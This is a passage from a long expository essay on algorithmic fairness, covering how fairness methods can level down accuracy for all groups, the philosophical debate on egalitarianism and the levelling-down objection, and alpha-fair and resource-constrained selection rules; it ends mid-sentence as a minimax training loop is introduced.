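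Developers could catch the damage by checking each group's results on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, none of the methods that Zietlow and colleagues analysed used held-out data to estimate error rates. Developers also need to judge models by the right measure. In the X-ray study, the researchers chose the settings that gave the worst-off group the best AUROC on held-out data. These settings had weak penalties, which did little harm but did not close the gaps between groups. Choosing the smallest gap on the same data would have led to a strong penalty and a model that performed worse for every group.

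When a model can't tell the groups apart, each change affects similar people in both groups, as with the lender who saw only three profiles. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a smaller gap then doesn't ensure that the disadvantaged group is better off. They raised the maximum depth of Fairlearn's decision trees from four levels to ten so that the models could distinguish women from men.

If the gap comes from poor performance on new images, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by blending similar photos into new synthetic ones. Accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 90.1% to 90.4%, but its recall fell by at least 1.6 points. They also divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the attribute. With four groups, the trade-off between the average and the worst-off group returned. A version of the method that focused on the worst-served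 group raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, but mean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

### Is there a general rate?

These studies can't support a single figure for how often fairness methods do harm. Even within one study, the answer depends on the measure. Accuracy fell for both sexes under six of the seven methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested on CelebA, while recall clearly fell for both under four. Of the other three methods, one lowered recall for the better-served sex and left it almost unchanged for the other, one raised it for the worse-served sex and lowered it for the other, and one raised it for both.

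The samples are also narrow. Researchers tend to test new or well-known methods on a handful of public datasets, and the 44 tasks in the largest study use only five of them. Results from the same dataset are likely to be similar, so the 44 tasks provide much less evidence than 44 unrelated cases. Of the studies here, only the Meta evaluation tested a system in commercial use, and its comparison of groups is based on one ad.

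There is strong evidence that existing fairness methods often make every group worse off when developers apply them to image classifiers. On tabular data, they seem more often to help one group at the other's expense. Strict levelling down is the hardest outcome to count, because the worse-off group's result rarely stays exactly the same, and in small groups a change of a point or two may be due to chance.

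## Is a smaller gap worth having if nobody gains?

Some of the fairness methods researchers tested on celebrity photos and chest X-rays narrowed a gap between groups but left every group worse off. Most people would call that a waste, but someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself could answer that the smaller gap had some value, even if not enough to justify making every group worse off.

Three of the four example models test this answer. Model 3 (97% accuracy for group A and 76% for group B) is better than Model 1 (95% and 75%) for both groups but has a slightly wider gap. Model 4 (74% for each) has no gap and is the worst of the three for both groups.

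### The levelling-down objection

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians want equality for some other moral reason, usually because they think unequal treatment is unjust. They object to how an inequality came about, so they don't object to one that nobody could have prevented.

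The telic view holds that inequality is bad in itself, apart from any bad effects such as envy, conflict or some people having power over others. To isolate this claim, Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know about each other, and compares two cases. In the first, half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and the other half at 200. In the second, everyone is at 140. The first case has the higher average (150), and its inequality can't cause envy or domination. Anyone who still thinks it is worse because of the inequality must think inequality is bad in itself.

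Now suppose that a disaster strikes only the better-off and brings them down to everyone else's level. The inequality has gone, so on the telic view the disaster was in one way a change for the better, although it helped nobody. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. In the starkest version, half the population is blind, and blinding the other half would be in one way an improvement. (Parfit contrasts this with moving one eye from each sighted twin to a twin born blind, a policy he is inclined to defend, because there the blind gain.)

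Nearly all telic egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they would condemn the blinding overall. Some of them think this answers the objection. Parfit (2012) disagrees, because a moral theory can also fail by making implausible claims about which facts make an outcome better or worse. The objection is that Model 4 is in no way better than Model 3, and even a telic egalitarian who firmly prefers Model 3 has to accept that Model 4 is better in one respect.

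### Does every improvement have to be better for somebody?

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces the objection's force to an idea he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. Temkin thinks it also explains much of the appeal of the Pareto principle, and that people rarely defend it because it seems too obvious.

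He argues that it is false. One counterexample comes from Parfit's own work. If a government uses up natural resources, its policy may also change who meets whom, and so which children are born. People living a century later then have poorer lives than others would have had, but the policy didn't make them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. Many people still think the outcome is worse. Another counterexample is proportional justice, which holds that people should fare well in proportion to how well they behave. If the cruel flourish and the kind suffer, that seems bad in a way that doesn't reduce to anybody's loss.

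These cases make it hard to rely on the Slogan as a universal principle, but they don't show that inequality is one of the exceptions. A person could accept both cases and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. Smilansky (2015) takes a similar position in *Reflections on Equality, Value and Paradox*, arguing that ordinary morality often makes some people worse off with no gain to anyone, but that the objection still has force against egalitarians.

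Temkin also reports an argument by the philosopher Ingmar Persson that prioritarians violate the spirit of the Slogan too. Suppose we can give the same benefit to someone badly off or to someone well off. A prioritarian thinks it better to give it to the badly off person, although the benefit is no larger for that person, so the extra value isn't value for anybody. Temkin concludes that levelling down is no reason to give up equality for priority. Prioritarians still have an advantage here, because they count every loss against an outcome and never have to find anything good in levelling down, but they can't explain that advantage by appealing to the Slogan.

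### People who choose equality at a pure loss

Parfit reports that many people find the telic view's implication absurd. *Pareto Damaging Behaviors* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) offers some evidence about how people behave when their own money is at stake. In the experiment, 58 people at the University of California, Berkeley each divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger 50 times, with three tokens worth a dollar.

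A subject might be able to either keep up to 80 tokens and pass up to 40, or keep up to 20 and pass up to 60. The only way to split the tokens equally without wasting some on both sides is to keep 40 and pass 40. Compared with keeping 80 and passing 40, this leaves the subject with 40 fewer tokens and the stranger with no more.

Fisman and colleagues analysed 53 subjects, after excluding five who often threw away tokens that both sides could have had. Ten (19%) made choices that reduced their own payoff with no gain to the stranger, and all 213 of these choices reduced inequality. At least four of the ten often chose exact equality. Liang and colleagues cite a higher figure, 31%, from the same team's 2007 work, but it counts people whose preferences could lead to such a choice.

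Some people will therefore accept a pure loss for the sake of equality, but they are a minority. Subjects were more willing to waste the stranger's money than their own. In 513 choices they reduced only the stranger's payoff, and 424 of those choices increased inequality, though some of these subjects may not have cared what the stranger got. The ten who gave up their own money differ from a developer who picks Model 4, because the developer would be reducing accuracy for other people.

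### Five positions on three models

Strict egalitarians, whom Parfit calls pure egalitarians, care only about equality. They rank Model 4 first and Model 3 last, and they would think Model 4 no worse than a model that was right for 95% of both groups. It's hard to find a philosopher who holds this as a complete theory. It is most plausible as a rule for particular goods that are meant to give people equal standing, such as votes. Giving some citizens two votes each wouldn't improve an election, even if nobody lost the vote they had. A rule of strict equality can also be applied without measuring welfare or agreeing on a degree of inequality aversion. But people want predictions about tumours or loans to be right for reasons that have nothing to do with their standing relative to others.

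Pluralist egalitarians value equality among other things, and Temkin (2003) says in *Egalitarianism Defended* that any reasonable egalitarian is a pluralist. For Temkin, equality is a part of fairness that concerns how people fare relative to one another. It is unfair, and therefore bad, if some are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. The members of B did nothing to earn their 24% error rate under Model 3. A pluralist can choose Model 3, regret that its gap is a point wider, and treat that regret as a reason to keep looking for something better.

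The difficulty is how much weight to give each value. Parfit compares everyone being at 150 with half being at 199 and half at 200, and most pluralists would accept that tiny inequality. If the alternative were half at 101 and half at 200, most would prefer equality. For cases in between, Parfit thinks pluralists have no principled way to decide and can only say what seems right. The formula mean − λ × gap doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to choose λ.

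Prioritarians hold that a person's claim to help depends on how badly off they are, whatever others have. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a parent of two children can move to a city, where the disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would gain more. Helping the disabled child seems more urgent, and that child's own situation is enough to explain why, without any comparison with the sibling. The same reasoning explains a preference for everyone at 140 in the divided world, since it helps the people who would otherwise be at 100.

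Temkin objects that prioritarianism isn't a concern for equality at all. If half of a population is at 10 and half at 20, and everyone's welfare rises a hundredfold, the difference between the halves grows from 10 to 1,000. A prioritarian sees only improvement, while an egalitarian can agree that the change is good overall and still think that the inequality got worse. The real disagreement between Temkin and prioritarians is over whether prioritarians have missed something here.

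Sufficientarians think what matters is that everyone has enough. Temkin describes a version by the philosopher Roger Crisp, who gives absolute priority to people whose lives are not yet sufficiently good and no priority to anybody above that level. In Crisp's example, one could give fine wine to 10 rich people, raising their welfare from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising theirs from 90 to 92. Crisp sees no reason to favour the merely rich. (Temkin suspects that readers agree because they are thinking of money, and forget that the rich in this example really do have worse lives.)

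This view has some appeal for predictive models. A gap between 99.5% and 99.9% may not matter, while a gap between 75% and 95% in cancer detection is alarming mostly because 75% isn't good enough. If the threshold were 80%, a sufficientarian would prefer Model 3 because it brings B closest to it. If it were 70%, both groups would have enough under all three models, and Crisp's version would rank them by total benefit. A cruder version that only counts how many people have enough would rank the three models equally, even though Model 4 makes far more mistakes.

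Conditional egalitarians think equality is valuable in itself, but only when it benefits at least one person. Nobody gains from Model 4, so on this view its equality has no value.

Nils Holtug's *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* (2007) argues that it is implausible to value a smaller gap only when someone gains. This condition does have strange results. Suppose a developer lowers Model 1's accuracy for A from 95% to 75% and leaves its accuracy for B at 75%. Closing the 20-point gap then has no value. But if B gains one hundredth of a point, almost the same reduction in the gap has its full value, and B's gain is too small to explain the difference.

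The comparisons are also hard to combine into a single ranking. A further model, Model 6, is right for 74% of A and 76% of B. It is better than Model 1 on equality because the gap is smaller and B gains a point. Model 4 has an even smaller gap, but nobody gains from it compared with either Model 6 or Model 1, so its greater equality has no value in either comparison. Model 4 therefore ties with both on equality, even though Model 6 beats Model 1. A conditional egalitarian could reply that the value of equality depends on which options we are comparing, but then that value is no longer a feature of the outcomes themselves.

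| Position | Ranking, best first | Is Model 4's equality good in any way? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4, 1, 3 | Yes, and nothing else matters |
| Pluralist egalitarian | 3, 1, 4, unless the gap has a very heavy weight | Yes, but the lost accuracy outweighs it |
| Prioritarian | 3, 1, 4 | No |
| Sufficientarian | 3, 1, 4, or a tie if only the number of people with enough counts | No |
| Conditional egalitarian | 3, 1, 4 | No, because nobody gains |

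So only strict egalitarians, and pluralists whose views are close to theirs, would choose Model 4. The others disagree only about whether there is anything to regret in choosing Model 3.

### Parity as a duty

The philosopher Sune Holm reads parity constraints as a form of deontic egalitarianism, the other kind in Parfit's distinction, and thinks this gives defenders of the constraints an answer to the levelling-down objection.

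As Parfit explains, deontic egalitarians don't think that inequality is bad in itself, so they needn't welcome its disappearance. They can say that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. The view also suits machine learning. Parfit notes that many deontic egalitarians would see no injustice if a gust of wind scattered goods unequally, but gaps in a model's accuracy rarely arise that way, because people chose the training data and decided that the model was ready to use.

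This defends a philosophical position, but I doubt that it justifies the rule. A parity constraint with no tolerance requires Model 4, whoever gains or loses. If its defenders adopt Parfit's wording, they have a reason to narrow the gap only where that benefits B, so they should reject Model 4 and need a different rule. If they keep the constraint as it is, they avoid saying that Model 4 is in any way a better outcome, but they must say that the developer has a duty to choose it anyway. That seems harder to justify than the telic view, because a telic egalitarian can at least name something that the sacrifice achieves.

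The constraint also doesn't measure what a deontic egalitarian cares about. Parfit points out that if the worry is favouritism, we have no reason to correct an unequal result when we honestly tried to distribute something equally but innocently failed. Yet a developer who worked hard on B's data and still ended up with a 20-point gap would fail the constraint, while one who never thought about B and got a small gap by luck would pass.

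### Can fairness count without violating the Pareto principle?

A result from economics raises another problem for deontic views. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) proves that, under certain conditions, any score that depends on something besides people's welfare must sometimes rank one outcome above another that everyone prefers.

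If a score depends on something other than welfare, there must be two situations, X and Y, where each person is as well off in X as in Y but Y scores higher. Giving everyone in X a little more of something they all like produces a third situation, X+. If the score is continuous, a small enough gift changes it only slightly, so X+ still scores lower than Y even though everyone is better off in X+ than in Y.

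Suppose a regulator scores models by mean accuracy and deducts three points if the gap comes from the developer's neglect.

| | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Cause of the gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 75% | Neglect | 91 − 3 = 88 |
| Y | 95% | 75% | Nothing anyone could fix | 91 |
| X+ | 96% | 76% | Neglect | 92 − 3 = 89 |

The regulator prefers Y to X+, although both groups do better under X+.

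Kaplow and Shavell's theorem applies to different views from Parfit's levelling-down objection. If accuracy stands for welfare, the gap is a fact about welfare, so even a strict egalitarian who looks only at the gap is a welfarist in Kaplow and Shavell's sense. That egalitarian violates the Pareto principle simply because they count gains to the better-off group against an outcome. The theorem applies to people who consider something other than welfare, such as who caused a gap, or whether groups have equal selection rates when being selected isn't what makes people better off. These include the deontic egalitarians who escape the levelling-down objection.

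*The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang 2000) answered early drafts of the argument by questioning its conditions. If continuity is not required, fairness can serve as a tiebreaker. A regulator who ranked models by mean accuracy, and considered neglect only when two models tied, would rank Y above X and X+ above both, and would never reject something that everyone prefers.

Fairness has very little influence as a tiebreaker and much more under Chang's main proposal, which selects the fairest option unless everyone would prefer another. In that case, they would all agree to waive their right to the fairest option. Kaplow and Shavell objected that the smallest saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replied that this could happen only if everyone wanted it to.

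The theorem also assumes independence, which means that the ranking of two options can't depend on what other options are available. Kaplow and Shavell think it would be absurd to give up this assumption, but Chang disagrees. Chang has a point about predictive models, because whether Model 1 treats group B unfairly seems to depend a good deal on whether the developer could have used Model 2 (90% for A and 85% for B) instead.

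Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) gave a second reply in a comment on the published article. They accepted the result for a single society in which people's preferences are fixed, but argued that welfarism usually also means using the same welfare function in every society. The theorem rules out variation between societies only with further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed, but thought the point irrelevant to the ideas of fairness they were attacking. Someone who believes that the punishment should fit the crime wants it to fit in this society, even when that makes no difference to anyone's welfare.

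A regulator could choose a high degree of inequality aversion because group B has suffered discrimination in the past, and then rank every available model by alpha-fairness. History would influence the choice, but the regulator would still never prefer a model that was worse for everyone. That could happen only if the regulator lowered one model's score and not another's for reasons unrelated to how well people do under them.

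### When lower accuracy helps somebody

Some of the best arguments for levelling down don't depend on equality being valuable in itself. They apply when a group loses accuracy but somebody gains something else.

This can happen when people compete for position. Suppose an employer has 100 jobs and 100 qualified applicants from each group. A model flags some qualified applicants and no unqualified ones, and the employer hires at random from the flagged applicants. Accuracy here means the share of qualified applicants the model flags.

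| Model | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Jobs for A | Jobs for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95 | 75 | 55.9 | 44.1 |
| Model 3 | 97 | 76 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| Model 4 | 74 | 74 | 50 | 50 |

Model 3 is more accurate than Model 1 for both groups, but it gets B slightly fewer jobs because each extra applicant flagged in A is another competitor. Model 4 is the least accurate for both groups but gets B the most jobs. It transfers jobs from A to B, although the accuracy table makes this look like levelling down. A utilitarian, a prioritarian and an egalitarian could all discuss this transfer without settling whether equality is valuable in itself.

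Entrenched advantage works the same way, but more slowly. If a lender predicts repayment well for group A, its members get cheaper loans, build up longer credit records and become even easier to predict. They may also use the money to outbid members of B for houses or to gain political influence. Making the model worse for A could therefore help B years later. But justifying this requires evidence that the advantage does build on itself and that lower accuracy would interrupt it. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers in fair machine learning don't do the measurement or analysis needed to justify levelling down.

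Another argument for parity, which Hardt and colleagues made for their own rule, is that it pushes whoever deploys the model to collect better data. Suppose a regulator forbids Model 3 and allows only Model 4 until the gap closes, and within a year the developer produces a model that is right for 97% of A and 90% of B. This model still has a gap of 7 points, so a regulator that required a gap of zero would have to relax the rule to allow it. Compared with Model 3, accuracy for group B is 2 points lower for one year and 14 points higher after that. Over five years, B does better on average than under Model 3 if the chance of such an improvement is above about 16%, assuming B is otherwise left with Model 4.

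Group A loses 23 points in the first year because of this, and even if the repair is certain, mean accuracy takes nearly seven more years to make up for the loss. A threat that the regulator never has to carry out would do much less harm. So would a fine or a deadline, which would put pressure on the company without giving its users a worse model in the meantime.

### Closed pools, pensions and missed cancers

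Mittelstadt and colleagues counter these reasons with the relational harms of levelling down, meaning the damage it does to relations between groups. Two US Supreme Court cases show why this is complicated.

In the early 1960s, a federal court ruled against segregation in the public facilities of Jackson, Mississippi, and the city closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this didn't deny anyone equal protection, because the city had closed the pools to everybody. Measured only by the gap in access, the result was perfect equality, but Black residents still had no public pool to use. The closure also insulted them, and Justice White wrote in dissent that it expressed an official view that they were unfit to associate with white people.

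*Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) points the other way. A federal law reduced some Social Security benefits for people who also had a government pension. It temporarily exempted women, and men who depended on their wives for support. Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, didn't qualify and sued. Congress had provided that if a court struck down the exemption, nobody would get it, so Mathews could win only by having it taken away from others. The Court let him sue anyway. It held that unequal treatment can be an injury even when equal treatment brings no money, partly because it can stigmatise people as inferior. (It then upheld the exemption, as a temporary protection for people who had planned their retirement around the old rules.)

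If the Court was right about Mathews, levelling down can benefit someone who gains no money or accuracy, because the law stops treating them as less deserving. Jackson's Black residents gained no such benefit, since the city closed the pools to avoid treating them as equals. The same reduction in a gap can therefore remove or inflict an insult, depending on why it happens and how people understand it. Neither case shows that equality is valuable when it makes no difference to anyone, because status was part of what people stood to gain or lose in both.

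A company that switched from Model 3 to Model 4 could easily cause resentment in both groups. Members of B would see that it preferred serving everybody badly to spending money on serving B well, and members of A might blame B for what they had lost. Announcing that it was suspending its model until it worked for B would probably be easier to defend.

The case for levelling down is at its weakest in cancer detection. In an earlier example, a hospital met a parity rule by cutting the number of cancers it found in group A from 90 to 70, the same as in group B, which left twenty more people in A with an undetected cancer. Patients don't compete to have their tumours detected, so this doesn't improve anyone's position in B. If scans were scarce, the hospital could offer the freed places to B and find more cancers there, but that would be moving a benefit rather than levelling down. A regulator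 who wants the hospital to improve can fine it instead. And it's hard to see how a woman in B whose cancer the hospital missed gains any respect when it starts missing more cancers in A. Temkin could still say that the result is fairer in one respect, but a pluralist who agreed with him would reject it because of the twenty missed cancers.

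## Who should be selected when the benefit is scarce?

A hospital can find more tumours in one group without missing any in the other. But a lender with only enough money for 100 loans can't do the same, because each loan it makes to one applicant is one it can't make to another.

### Shareable and scarce benefits

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give an example of each kind of decision. The United States could screen every adult for diabetes, but screening costs patients time and money, so it's worthwhile only for people with a risk above about 1.5%. A model that doesn't know patients' race or ethnicity underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one that wasn't worth the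 cost to them. Adding race and ethnicity corrects both mistakes, so judged by health alone it is a Pareto improvement. (They note that it could also reinforce beliefs in inherent racial differences.)

The other example is a simulated city that offers people free rides to court so that they don't miss a hearing and risk arrest. The city has $10,000 to spend, and 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have court dates. Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The most efficient policy gives Black residents about 30% of the rides and increases court appearances by 730. Splitting the rides equally increases them by 710.

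The Pareto principle rules out policies that waste the city's budget, but it doesn't rank these policies, because each is better for one group and worse for the other. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans to choose, only 19% picked the most efficient policy. The most common choice was an equal split, and many people wanted to give Black residents more than half of the rides.

### Selecting whoever adds most to welfare

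Chen, Hooker and Leben apply alpha-fairness to this kind of choice. In their model, each person has a baseline welfare b, which is what they have if they are rejected, and a selection benefit a, which they gain if they are selected. Selecting someone raises the alpha-fair score by

gain = [(b + a)^(1−α) − b^(1−α)] / (1 − α), when α is not 1

gain = ln(b + a) − ln(b), when α = 1

The score is a sum with one term for each person, so the gain from selecting one person doesn't depend on who else gets a place. The planner can therefore rank everyone by their gain and fill the places from the top (a greedy rule).

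Suppose there is one place and two candidates.

| | Baseline | Benefit | Gain at alpha 0 | Gain at alpha 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.47 |

At alpha 0 the planner selects person 1, who benefits more. At alpha 1 the planner compares proportional gains and selects person 2, whose welfare would rise by 60%, compared with 50% for person 1. The choice changes at an alpha of about 0.78. It also depends on where the planner sets the zero point of the welfare scale, as in other alpha-fair comparisons.

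The greedy rule doesn't use group membership. If a poor member of group A and a rich member of group B would benefit equally, any positive alpha favours the poor member, even if B is the poorer group on average. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes an alternative that combines the welfare of each group's members into a group score, then applies the alpha-fair formula again to those scores. This leads to different choices for most positive values of alpha.

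A planner might also want alpha to depend on the overall level of welfare. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) describes welfare functions whose aversion to inequality changes in this way. One version, meant for triage, is more utilitarian when welfare is low, so an overwhelmed hospital would concentrate on doing the most good in total and give the worst-off patients more priority once conditions improved. Another version is more averse to inequality when welfare is low.

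### When does the best selection satisfy a parity rule?

Now suppose there are ten places, and groups A and B have ten candidates each. The baseline is 2 for members of A and 1 for members of B. Benefits in A run from 0.1 to 1.0 in equal steps. The table shows how many people the greedy rule selects from each group under three assumptions about B.

| Benefits in B | Alpha 0 | Alpha 1 | Alpha 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
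| The same as in A | 5 from A, 5 from B | 3 from A, 7 from B | 1 from A, 9 from B |
| Half as large as in A | 7 from A, 3 from B | 5 from A, 5 from B | 3 from A, 7 from B |
| Four people gain 0.1 to 0.4, six lose 0.1 to 0.6 | 8 from A, 2 from B | 7 from A, 3 from B | 6 from A, 4 from B |

If the groups benefit equally, demographic parity (equal selection rates) is best when alpha is 0, but a planner with a substantial aversion to inequality would think parity gives B too few places. If members of B benefit half as much, perhaps because they had less preparation, parity is best when alpha is 1.

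In the bottom row, selection would harm six members of B, just as a loan can harm a borrower who later defaults. However large alpha is, the greedy rule never selects more than four people from B. To fill all ten places and equalise the selection rates, the planner would have to take a place from someone in A who would gain 0.5 and give it to someone in B who would lose 0.1. This would make both people worse off, so it is not justified at any value of alpha. Selecting four people from each group would also equalise the rates, but that is levelling down, because two people in A would lose their places and nobody would gain.

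Equalised odds compares the groups' selection rates among people with the same outcome. In the middle row, suppose that nine members of A and six members of B would repay a loan, and that these people would benefit most. At an alpha of 0.5, the greedy rule selects six people from A and four from B. This selection satisfies equalised odds because it includes two-thirds of those who would repay in each group and nobody who would default, whereas the selections at alpha 0 and alpha 1 don't satisfy it.

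Predictive rate parity requires the same share of selected people to repay in each group. Everyone selected at alphas of 0, 0.5 and 1 would repay, so all three selections satisfy the rule. The planner therefore cannot use it to decide whether group A should get seven places or five.

Chen, Hooker and Leben similarly find that alpha-fairness can justify demographic parity or equalised odds under certain conditions but often requires departing from them, and that predictive rate parity is of limited use. Some value of alpha will often produce equal selection rates, but that value changes with the benefits and baselines, so it would be odd to hold a fixed view about inequality and expect parity everywhere.

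### Who wins and loses inside each group

If everyone in a group has the same baseline, alpha-fair selection within that group starts with the people who would benefit most. Inequality aversion changes only how many people are selected from each group. In the middle row, raising alpha from 0 to 1 moves two places from members of A who would have gained 0.5 and 0.4 to members of B who gain 0.35 and 0.3. The people with the most to gain in both groups keep their places, and the five members of B with the least to gain still get nothing.

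Wilms and Heitz studied the same question for a decision-maker who trades their own benefit against a fairness score. They proved that every optimal trade-off uses a separate cutoff for each group, applied to a person's chance of success. The result covers many fairness scores, including those based on equality, priority for the worse-off, and maximin. But with some scores, the best rule for a group can be to select the people below the cutoff and reject those above it.

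This can happen if selection helps some people and harms others, but not if the score compares selection rates or if selection helps everyone on average. In one of their examples, which they compare to a treatment with severe side effects, a patient gains 1 from treatment if they are ill and loses 1 if they are well. The hospital gains 1 from treating someone ill and loses 0.5 from treating someone well, so without a fairness rule it treats anyone with more than a one-third chance of being ill. Groups A and B are the same size. On average, members of A have a 62.5% chance of being ill and members of B have a 45% chance, so A benefits more from the treatment.

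The hospital can narrow the gap by raising B's cutoff, which spares some patients in B a treatment that would probably harm them. It can also make A worse off, and it loses least by treating members of A who are probably well. Once it is treating everybody in A, it can lower A's welfare further only by turning patients away, and it loses least by starting with those most likely to be ill. Refusing a patient who is certain to be ill lowers A's total welfare by 1, and the hospital loses 1. The hospital would have to refuse five patients with a 60% chance of being ill to lower A's welfare by the same amount, and it would lose 2.

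Rules of this kind make up the frontier for every gap below 0.18. The sickest patients in A lose most, and their loss does nothing for B. If the hospital judged fairness by the welfare of the worse-off group instead of by the gap, it would have no reason to turn them away. (There is no limit on the number of treatments in this example, so the hospital isn't freeing places for B either.)

In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) say that a model cherry-picks when it selects weaker candidates over stronger ones from the same group. They describe a university that must have the same graduation rate among the women and the men it admits. Suppose it admits 100 women, of whom 90 will graduate, while only 75% of the men it admits will. It doesn't want to admit fewer men, so it has to lower the women's rate to 75%. It could admit another 100 women with a 60% chance of graduating, or just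 20 who are certain to drop out. A university that wants to teach as few extra students as possible will choose the 20. It then satisfies the rule by rejecting women with a reasonable chance of graduating in favour of women with none, whose failure may reinforce prejudice against women.

Favier and Calders proved that demographic parity and equality of opportunity never force a developer to cherry-pick. With measures such as precision (the share of selected people who succeed), there are always some groups and objectives for which every optimal model cherry-picks. Their proof doesn't show how common such cases are. Baumann found the same problem in bail decisions, where requiring equal precision can make it optimal to release the defendants in one group who are most likely to reoffend.

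A model can apply separate cutoffs to different groups even when it isn't given group membership. Wilms and Heitz tested an existing method on the Adult census data without giving it the protected attribute. When the method reduced the difference in selection rates to 5 percentage points, it in effect lowered the cutoff for one group and raised it for the other, presumably because group membership could be predicted from other characteristics in the data. They ask whether the law should treat such a model differently from one that uses group membership openly.

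### How the number of places changes the cost of parity

Scarcity also changes what counts as levelling down. Suppose a clinic has a fixed number of specialist appointments for two groups, A and B, and wants to make the lower group's detection rate as high as possible. If A's rate is higher, the clinic can move appointments from A to B until the rates are equal. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, proved that helping the worst-off group as much as possible always leads to equality if each extra place improves a group's result. A's loss is then a transfer to B. The clinic would be levelling down if it equalised the rates by leaving appointments unused.

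The loss from such a transfer depends on the number of places. In the next example, groups A and B each have 100 candidates. In A, 40 have a 90% chance of success and 60 have a 20% chance. In B, 20 have a 90% chance and 80 have a 20% chance.

| Places | Most successes possible | Successes with equal selection rates | Cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 60 | 54 | 47 | 7 |
| 140 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

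With 20 places, the selector can achieve parity by choosing only strong candidates, because each group has at least ten. With 60 places, parity requires passing over ten strong candidates in A for ten weak ones in B. With 140 places, every strong candidate gets in and only the weak ones compete for the remaining places.

Goethals and colleagues derived general limits on how many successes can be lost to parity, based on the number of places that must move from one group to the other. Each move loses at most one success, and the number of moves can't exceed the number of places, the number of people rejected, or the size of the smaller group. Parity therefore can't reduce successes by many if almost everyone is selected, almost nobody is, or one group is tiny. With very few places, however, even a small number of lost successes can be a large share of the total.

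Goethals and colleagues also measured the loss of precision on six datasets, at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. On average, equal selection rates lowered precision by 0.1 percentage points for images of skin lesions and by 6.9 points for a task on celebrity photos. Equality of opportunity lowered it less, by at most 1.4 points on average. The loss was greatest at low selection rates in four of the datasets, at medium rates in one and at high rates in one. Rodolfa and colleagues had found almost no loss of precision in programmes with short lists. Goethals and colleagues agree only for cases in which far more people need help than the programme can take and the model is good at finding them.

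Developers who ignore capacity can also get misleading results. When Goethals and colleagues varied the number of people selected by models from three standard fairness methods, the difference in selection rates between groups varied widely, so a model that is fair at its default cutoff may not be fair when the budget changes. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tested parity rules when only 25% of people could get help. On a diabetes dataset, its version of demographic parity reached just 0.6% of the people who needed help, while equalised odds reached about 25%, no better than a lottery. The 0.6% result seems to reflect how the paper implemented demographic parity more than demographic parity itself. Selecting the highest-risk quarter of each group would satisfy demographic parity exactly and, with any useful model, do better than a lottery.

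Parity can greatly reduce the number of selected people who succeed if the model knows much less about one group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) studied this problem in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*. Suppose there are 20 places, and 20 of the 100 people in each group would succeed. In group A, the model can identify 20 people who each have an 80% chance of succeeding, and the other 80 each have a 5% chance. In group B, it can't tell people apart, so everyone has a 20% chance.

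| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most successes | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Equal selection rates | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equality of opportunity, or maximin | 4 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Proportional fairness | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without a fairness rule, group B gets no places, although its members are just as likely to succeed as A's. Equality of opportunity requires the same number of successes in each group, so B needs four times as many places as A, and the selector has to hand out B's places by lottery. As the model's predictions for B get worse, this requirement can send nearly all the places to people who won't benefit.

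Proportional fairness is the alpha 1 rule applied to each group's average number of successes. Bachmat and Livni Navon proved that with two equally large groups, it always achieves at least half as many successes as the most efficient rule, apart from a small allowance for prediction errors. They also propose a weaker form of equality of opportunity, which compares each group's successes with the number it would have if it received every place. In the example, that number is 16 for A and 4 for B, so splitting the places evenly gives each group half of what it could have achieved. With two groups, this rule also achieves at least half of the maximum number of successes.

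The weaker rule avoids allocating most places by lottery, but it takes the model's lack of information about B as given. This weakens the incentive to collect better data, which Hardt and colleagues wanted equality of opportunity to create.

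## What changes if the aim is to protect the worst-off group?

A developer can close a gap between groups without helping anybody. Someone who wants to help the worse-off group can instead aim at that group's results directly, either by making them as good as possible or by setting a minimum that every group must reach.

### Training for the worst-off group

Maximin can guide training as well as the choice between finished models. With two groups, the developer looks for the model that minimises

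max(e_A, e_B),

where e_A and e_B are the groups' average errors. Computer scientists call this minimax, because it makes the largest error as small as possible. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, describes it as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, because it looks only at the worst-off group but counts everyone in that group equally.

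A maximum is harder to minimise than an average. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, got round this by turning the problem into a series of ordinary training runs. A standard loop of this kind has four steps:

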